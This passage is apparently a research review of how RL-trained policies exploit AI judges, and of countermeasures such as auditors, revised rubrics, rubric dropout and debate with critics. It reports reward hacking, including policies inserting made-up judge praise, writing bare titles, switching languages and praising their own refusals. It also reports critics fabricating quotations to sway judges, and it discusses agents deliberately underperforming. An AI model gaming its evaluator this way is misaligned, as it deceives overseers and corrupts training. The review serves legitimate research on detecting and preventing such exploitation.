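Even a short record would reveal repetition on this scale, because about nine in ten randomly sampled stories would contain the line. Rarer patterns are easier to miss. If 5% of stories share a line, a sample of ten has only about a 9% chance of including it at least twice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI detector looked for cheating by coding agents. Comparing ten attempts raised the detector's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.63, but the score stayed at 0.4 or below for a class of cheating the survey calls semantic.

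A judge that notices a pattern may still be unable to remove it. Suppose the judge takes two points off every story with the stock opening. Under GRPO, the deduction has no effect if all eight stories for a prompt have the opening. If openings vary independently, this happens in about 43% of groups (0.9⁸) when 90% of stories have the opening, and in about 92% when 99% do. The judge therefore has to act while the policy still writes some stories without the opening.

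### Bias or a real difference in quality

A record of scores does not show whether the scores were right. A gap in scores between regression and classification could reflect bias, better work or both, as with Li and colleagues' original results.

A coach could subtract the gap from every regression score, but a program could do that too. A coach that also plans what to reward could do more damage by misreading the gap. If it wrongly concluded that it had been too hard on classification, it might start giving mediocre classification work high scores, which would weaken the agents' incentive to do it well.

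Only an outside check can separate the two explanations. Suppose experts score 50 regression actions and 50 classification actions without seeing the coach's scores. The coach's scores turn out to be 1.0 points above the experts' for regression and 0.1 above for classification, which suggests a bias of 0.9 points towards regression. If the difference between the coach's score and the experts' has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of that estimate is

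2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.4

The 95% interval for the bias then runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.2 points would take about 800 actions of each type, and the estimate could go out of date as the policy changed.

### An auditor for planted biases

Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL to study when policies exploit known biases and whether an AI auditor can detect it. One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge, using the same model, checked only for a planted feature and added a 0.5 bonus if it was present. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score but could track the two parts separately.

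The bonus rewarded particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a set format. The researchers tried each one on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. The table shows when exploitation began and when the auditor estimated it began.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Auditor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | Step 75 |
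| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | Step 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | Step 132 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | Step 301 | Step 383 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | Step 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | Step 482 |
| Instructions | Blessings | – | Never | – |
| Medical | Set format | – | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. The policy took longest to exploit the preference for self-praise, which had the lowest ratios. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger spreads more easily if it tends to appear in correct answers, although six runs are too few to establish the relationship.

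The auditor was an AI agent that read a log of the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but could not see the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, wrote code to count the suspected feature and narrowed down when the feature began to rise sharply. It found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the timing were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the set format, which spread gradually. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six, even when they could see the scores. This is good evidence that a record of training can reveal exploitation that is not visible in individual answers.

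The test was still easier than a real audit. Each of the six runs had a single planted bias that the policy had exploited, so this comparison does not show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm. The auditor could also look back from late checkpoints, where the exploit was obvious, whereas a live monitor would have to recognise it as it emerged. The auditor did not change the scoring, but Wang and colleagues suggest using its findings to repair the reward as a next step.

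### Revising the judge's instructions

In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) had a second model revise the judge's instructions during training, a method they call Meta Policy Optimization. They trained a 1.5B Qwen2 model to write essays. After every ten batches, the second model received a sample of recent essays, the judge's scores and the current rubric. It looked for errors and loopholes in the scoring, then wrote a new rubric. It did this 40 times in one pass through the data.

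GPT-4o compared essays from the resulting policies. The table shows their Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a row. The second model had 72 billion parameters in both rows.

| Judge | Untrained policy | Fixed basic instructions | Fixed expert instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 794 | 984 | 1084 | 1168 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 889 | 1111 | 706 | 1244 |

With the larger judge, the expert's instructions led to a worse policy than no training. The policy often wrote only a title, which the judge still often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeats with the same random seed also failed. The same instructions worked well with the smaller judge, so a developer who tested them there and then upgraded the judge would have ended up with a much worse policy.

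Revising the instructions did not prevent exploitation. Those policies also sometimes wrote only titles, gave very short answers or switched to Chinese, but they recovered after the second model identified these problems and changed the rubric.

GPT-4o's ratings may not be a reliable gold measure here. On a summarisation task, GPT-4o preferred a policy trained with instructions it had helped to refine, although the policy trained with revised instructions wrote summaries closer to human-written ones. Tasks with reference answers are a better check. On ethical dilemmas, the policy trained with revised instructions agreed with people's verdicts 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for basic instructions. On mathematics, it solved 50.4% of problems, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative, but that difference could be due to chance.

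### A reviser with memory

Kim and colleagues' second model carried forward only the latest rubric. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their second model a memory of earlier revisions, including proposals it had rejected. Every five training steps, this "designer" reads recent answers and their scores on each part of the rubric, then proposes several changes.

The designer can change the scoring method as well as the criteria. If a policy starts to invent statistics, for example, a new criterion against unsupported figures may barely lower an answer's average score, but a separate penalty can cancel out the benefit of inventing them. The system rescores recent answers under both the current and proposed rules, and adopts a proposal only if it fixes the problem and leaves sound scores mostly unchanged.

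The policy in the main experiments was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B scored its answers. The table shows average quality ratings from three other models.

| Training method | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| EvoRS without memory | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Final EvoRS scoring rules, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

Memory added 3.3 points in role-play but almost nothing in writing. In the last row, using the final rules from the start gave no improvement in role-play, even though they included all the revisions the designer had kept. Most of the benefit in role-play seems to have come from changing the rules as the policy changed. Rules suited to a well-trained policy may give an untrained one too little guidance.

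The policy also gamed its reward less often with EvoRS. The researchers listed patterns of reward hacking before comparing the methods, and did not show the list to the designer. On writing tasks, the rate of these patterns was 7.7% before training, 13.8% after training with a fixed general rubric and 6.5% after training with EvoRS.

Another comparison used a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, whose role-play score was 64.5 before training. EvoRS raised it to 66.4 with the 27B judge and to 65.7 with an 8B judge. A method with fixed rubrics lowered it to 62.0 with the 27B judge and to 62.8 with the 8B one. Revising the scoring mattered more here than using a larger judge. The judges differed in their training, so size may not explain the small differences between their results.

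EvoRS is still not the coach that Li, Ren and Yan propose, because the model that awards scores reads one answer at a time and a separate model has the memory.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

A scoring rule can also change at random. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed part of each rubric at every training step. They used the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt, so the scores of those answers stayed comparable.

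Suppose two answers each lead the rest of their group by 4 points. One leads because a trick satisfies a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other because it does better on four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the trick's lead is either 4 or 0, while the broader lead is between 1 and 3 points in 14 of 16 cases. The trick therefore gets a noisier training signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why dropout might work, not an established mechanism.

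They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. For the 8B model on science, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. When they randomly dropped about half the criteria at each step, the peak was slightly higher and the score later fell 16.4 points. On medicine, the average gold score late in training was 30.1 with dropout and 28.2 without it.

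Dropout adds noise to the scores, which usually slows learning, but it does not seem to have slowed everything equally. Policies trained with dropout reached similar peaks at similar times to those trained without it, and scored almost as well on the full training rubrics. This makes it less likely that dropout merely delayed the exploitation. The advantage also lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. However, each condition had only one run, and the gold scores still fell.

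Removing too much of the rubric made things worse in medicine, where dropping about 60% of the criteria led to a lower gold score than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers also did worse than leaving the rubric alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method may have put the most weight on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved gold scores further for every model size in both subjects. But dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks, and because the gold judge also used rubrics, the results can't show whether dropout helps with qualities that rubrics leave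 out.

### Retraining the judge on its mistakes

Developers can also change the judge's weights. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The retraining also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges across two datasets. But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

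The new training examples need correct labels, because a judge that learns from its own wrong labels may repeat its mistakes with more confidence. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes one way to reduce this risk. Its reward model scores the evidence that a policy extracts from a long document. During training, the method keeps the judgments that are consistent with known outcomes and retrains the reward model on them. This works only where developers know the outcome. Even then, a policy can sometimes reach a correct answer from poor evidence, so the method may keep some wrong judgments.

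Other methods try to do without an outside check. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains a model to write a rubric for each question while a small judge stays frozen. The rubric writer earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to rank two answers correctly, but the answer pairs come entirely from the policy's own output. In *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, copies of one model criticise and revise one another's solutions, and a critique earns a reward if it helps another copy improve. The paper reports stable training without an external judge.

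Li, Ren and Yan consider a similar arrangement, in which the coach and the agents learn together. They leave open whether such a system could avoid settling into a bad state, such as one where the coach praises poor work and the agents keep producing it. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives some reason for concern. It describes a run in which a model treated its own most common answer as correct. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the training score kept rising.

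A limited outside check can help if developers use it on the right problems. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which known answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Developers could use a record of the judge's scores to choose the problems, for instance by looking for recent jumps.

### A moving target

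Changing the judge can make training less stable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that optimising a policy on a series of different reward models makes it harder for training to settle. If one version of a rubric rewards headings and the next penalises them, the policy may learn to add headings and then remove them, without getting better at anything else.

EvoRS reduces this problem by keeping the scoring rules fixed between revisions and rejecting proposals that don't help. Without the option to reject every proposal, the role-play score fell by 1.8 points and the writing score by 0.2.

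A changing judge also makes the training score less useful as a measure of progress. In Kim and colleagues' runs, the second model added criteria and widened the range of possible scores, so the reward could rise even if the essays did not improve. Later rubrics also tended to give the same essays a smaller share of the available points than earlier rubrics did. Developers who revise the judge therefore need a separate, fixed gold measure, or at least a set of old answers to rescore after each revision.

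A changing scorer may only delay exploitation. Gupta and Joshi compare studies that reward a model for its confidence in its own answers. When a frozen copy of the model supplied the confidence score, the model being trained exploited it near step 100. When the current model supplied the score, training stayed stable for all 150 steps, but longer runs in other studies collapsed.

### Agents that influence the record

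A coach with memory also gives agents a way to affect their future scores. Suppose failed runs earn nothing, and the coach gives 8 points to any finished run until 80% of runs finish, then lowers the score for mediocre runs to 5. Agents that finish 75% of their runs would average 6 points. Agents that improve to 95% but still do mediocre work would average 4.75, so they would earn more by staying below the 80% threshold.

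Ordinary training would not directly teach agents to hold back to avoid triggering the coach's change of plan. The algorithm credits an action with scores from the same attempt, but the change of plan lowers scores on later attempts. A policy that could infer the coach's plan might hold back deliberately, but only if it cared about rewards beyond the current attempt. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in o3, but their results do not show that a policy would care about those later rewards.

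Agents could also influence the record through what they write. Liu and colleagues' policy, for example, refused requests and then praised its own refusals. If a second model read many such answers and accepted the praise, it might add a rubric criterion that rewards refusals, and the judge would then score later refusals even higher. Unlike a stateless judge's wrong verdict, which affects one update, a wrong rubric entry affects every update until someone corrects it.

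An agent's prose can influence a summary written by a model more easily than counts computed by a program. Developers could also test each proposed rubric on answers whose quality they already know. EvoRS does something similar when it rescores old answers, but this protects against a bad revision only if the system correctly identifies which old scores were sound.

### Telling the judge what its scores are for

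A judge that knows its scores will train an agent might look harder for tricks, since rewarding a trick could make the agent use it more often. It might also score a struggling agent leniently to avoid discouraging it, or favour answers that resemble its own. Li, Ren and Yan list favouring similar answers among the known biases of AI judges, and a judge that understood its role in training might do this more systematically.

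The planned coach would deliberately score the same work differently as training progresses. A mediocre run might earn an 8 early on and a 5 later. This could help agents learn the basics first, but it would make the coach harder to audit. A change in scores could reflect the coach's teaching plan, a bias or a change in the quality of the work, and an auditor might not be able to tell which from the log.

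Kim and colleagues told their second model to look for exploitation, which gave it some information about how the scores were used. Their main comparisons varied the judge's instructions and the sizes of the models, but not the information the judge had about the purpose of its scores.

That effect could be measured without training a policy. An experimenter could have the same judge grade the same answers twice, telling it the second time that the scores will be used for training. If the correct answers are known, changes in the judge's false positives and false negatives would show whether it had become more accurate or merely stricter or more lenient. About 1,000 wrong answers would be enough to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 10% to 14%. In another run, the experimenter could instead tell the judge that the developer will discard the model if its scores are low, to test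 whether the judge responds to the purpose of the scores or to the consequences for the model it is grading.

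## Training with a second model that argues against the answer

A developer who can't get a stronger judge may still be able to give a weak one better information. In debate training, a second model called the *critic* reads the policy's answer and argues against it, and the judge reads both the answer and the argument before deciding. The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the answer. A critic as capable as the policy may find mistakes that a weaker judge would miss, so the judge only has to check whether the objection is right.

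### Why an argument might help a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. Each agent answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the considerations the agents raise, without having to think of every one.

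The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the best way to win is to answer honestly. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Counting prime numbers is an example of how this could hold. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge can't count that high. The agent must also state how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep splitting the disputed half until only one number is left, which takes about 30 rounds, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

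In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who checks a single proposed answer can settle problems in the class NP. If two perfect players debate the answer, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably contains much harder problems. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. Real models don't play perfectly, and the theorem assumes a judge that follows an exact procedure and can't be swayed by persuasion.

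The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, developers can use the policy's first answer and drop the rest.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested the idea on competition mathematics with AI models in all the roles. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved the problems, and the same weights with a different prompt criticised the solutions. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

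The judge read each solution and its critique before voting. The solver's reward, r, was the share of the eight votes that favoured its solution, and the critic earned 1 − r. If a critique exposes a mistake and cuts the votes for a wrong solution from six to two, the solver's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the critic gets 0.75.

The judge remains frozen and stateless, but the critic changes along with the solver. If the solver finds a new trick, any critique that exposes it earns a high reward, so the critic can learn to look for it.

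Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to add comments written as if by the judge or an approving critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy answered 128, because each of the first seven letters may or may not remain. It assumed that letter 9 would always come next, but that letter might already be typed or might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities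 for letter 9, which gives 704 orders. The policy's response included made-up remarks from the judge praising its logic, and the real judge accepted the answer.

With a critic, the relationship between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The table shows the peak accuracy on held-out problems.

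| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.74% | 4 |
| Known answers | 77.30% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues treat training on known answers as an approximate ceiling and calculate how much of the gap the critic closed:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

This is a gain of only 2.1 percentage points, and the share of the gap closed is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from one run. The critic would have closed 37% of the gap if the ceiling were one point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower. The researchers put the probability that the critic gave the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the estimate treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

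The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a policy trained with the judge alone could end up well below 72.63%.

Slower training could explain part of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three runs without a critic differed only in random seed, so the main comparison doesn't show how long a policy trained without a critic would take to exploit the judge at the lower rate. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because the solver learned and then leveled off. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different checkpoints, later solvers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, but didn't consistently improve after that.

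In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained policies on only a fifth of the problems. When the reward was based on known answers, the policy did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The difference in reward was much smaller when the judge provided it. They infer that skill at persuading a judge generalises more easily than mathematical skill. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a policy's answers to many others.

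### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could compensate for a weaker judge by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge faster than it had exploited the standard judge. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critique alone.

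The reply gave no advantage with the standard judge, whose accuracy was already stable. For this policy, an extra round of argument therefore partly substituted for a better judge.

But the arguments were poor. The critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. In its reply, the solver used bold text, capital letters and accusations. The judge focused more on mathematical details when it saw the reply, which may explain why the extra round helped despite the reply's tone.

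### The critic exploits the judge too

Debate adds a second model, the critic, which can also gain reward by exploiting the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the judge favoured long critiques, so the critic learned to write longer arguments and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the study that the solver's accuracy collapsed.

A fall in Youden's index, J, could explain the collapse. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.5. If the critic's arguments lead the judge to accept only 5% of each, J falls to zero. A critic can therefore make a judge much stricter but much worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

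Kenton and colleagues prevented the collapse by penalising critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated. The limits also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. The researchers think exploitation is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

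Instructions did little to restrain the critic. The standard prompt included instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. But it received more reward for getting solutions rejected, and by late training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It behaved the same way when prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

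When the researchers told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, training with the reward soon taught it to ignore that instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction. They describe this as a mild test, since a tendency learned in earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

The method sometimes worked as the researchers had hoped. In one case, the solver based its minimum for an expression on a value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out within its 100-word limit, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the answer. In another case, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the steps and dismissed the objection.

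Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who defends a client regardless of guilt. On this view, a dishonest critique is acceptable if it leads to a better solver, because developers discard the critic after training. But the judge still has to tell good objections from bad ones, so debate makes judging easier only when the critic does more than persuade.

### Alternatives that did not help

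Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions and choose the better one, expecting a correct solution to make the mistakes in a wrong one more obvious. The policy exploited this judge faster than one that graded single solutions, because the judge's choice depended on more than correctness. When they required short, numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster than in the ordinary runs, perhaps because the format interfered with the policy's mathematics.

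Allowing draws, or using a frozen critic (one that did not learn during training), gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic. A frozen critic and a frozen judge form another fixed scorer, so the solver can learn which mistakes they both miss.

The research group Arcadia Alignment found less benefit from improving the critic. It simulated training, without training any models, by sampling 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the samples that scored best for each player. On programming problems, selecting the solutions with the highest judge scores lowered accuracy. Adding critiques largely fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques gave no clear further gain.

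The difference may come from the amount of optimisation. Selecting from a pool of solutions can find one that happens to fool a critic, but it can't train the solver to use a trick that works on the next question. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main experiments and could not rule out a small benefit from a better critic. Adding a round in which the solver replied improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

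Kenton and colleagues also tested whether rewarding a critic for the truth would make it helpful. They froze the solver and used known answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It could recognise many errors but had trouble getting the judge to act on them. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed them too rarely.

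### A critic that made the judge too strict

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic exploited the judge for much of training. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes called a solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply.

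Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than with the weak judge alone. This can happen as long as J stays above zero. For example, if acceptance falls from 90% to 30% for correct solutions and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones, J falls only from 0.5 to 0.25.

Wells and colleagues also used the policy's original model as a stronger judge. The critic developed the same habit, but more slowly, and it affected the verdicts less. This is some evidence that a stronger judge reduces exploitation by a critic as well as by a solver, although they ran each configuration only once.

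The two studies' accuracy figures are hard to compare because their setups differed. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their policy could already solve, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team handicapped the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's team used harder problems, a more capable policy and much shorter critiques. In both studies, a critic with enough freedom learned to sway the judge with language that had little to do with the mathematics.

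### When a judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured whether a critic helped judges label answers correctly, without training any models on the labels. It compared debate with a set-up in which the judge read only the solver's answer and supporting arguments. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

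| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with critic | Own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
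| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false negatives hardly changed. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's view without testing it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability.

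Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and concluded that a weak judge benefits from debate only if it is above a certain level of capability. This limits how far debate can replace a stronger judge. The finding is consistent with the gains that Kenton and colleagues found with their weakened judge, because that judge may still have been above that level.

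The critics in the two studies also had different incentives. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the answer, so its position was useful evidence. In the successful pairings, the judge became about as accurate as the critic. A critic trained to win will oppose nearly every answer, so its opposition is almost no evidence that the answer is wrong. The judge then has to assess the content of each objection, which is harder. A test of untrained critics could therefore overestimate how useful they will be after training.

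Replies after the first critique made almost no difference to the labels. Elasky and colleagues recommend using a single critique when the aim is only to label answers, but they leave open whether longer debates are more useful in training.

### Beyond mathematics

Kenton and colleagues have not tested debate training on tasks without a definite answer. On such tasks, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that only sounds plausible. But their mathematics task may have been unusually hard for the judge in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer, so even after the critic had found a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. A judge of an essay or a research plan could lower the score for the flaw alone.

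The closest evidence comes from debates without training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over claims about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

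Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. These results show that a judge can start with fairly accurate views and still gain little from a debate. But Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to each side, so it's unclear from these results whether a policy would learn to give better answers.

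In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models outside mathematics, using a different form of debate on reading comprehension. One model broke a claim into smaller claims, and another estimated the probability that each was true. Neither improved reliably. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach. But the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the one that broke down claims barely changed during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when debaters do learn.

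For open-ended tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as the gold measure. This measure could miss exploits that work on both judges, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A convincing test would also need people to read some of the answers.

Debate could suit long agent tasks well, because a critic could point the judge to one bad action among fifty. No experiment described here has trained a critic to do this. Given the made-up quotations in the weakened-judge experiment, one precaution would be to have a program check that anything the critic quotes appears in the agent's log.
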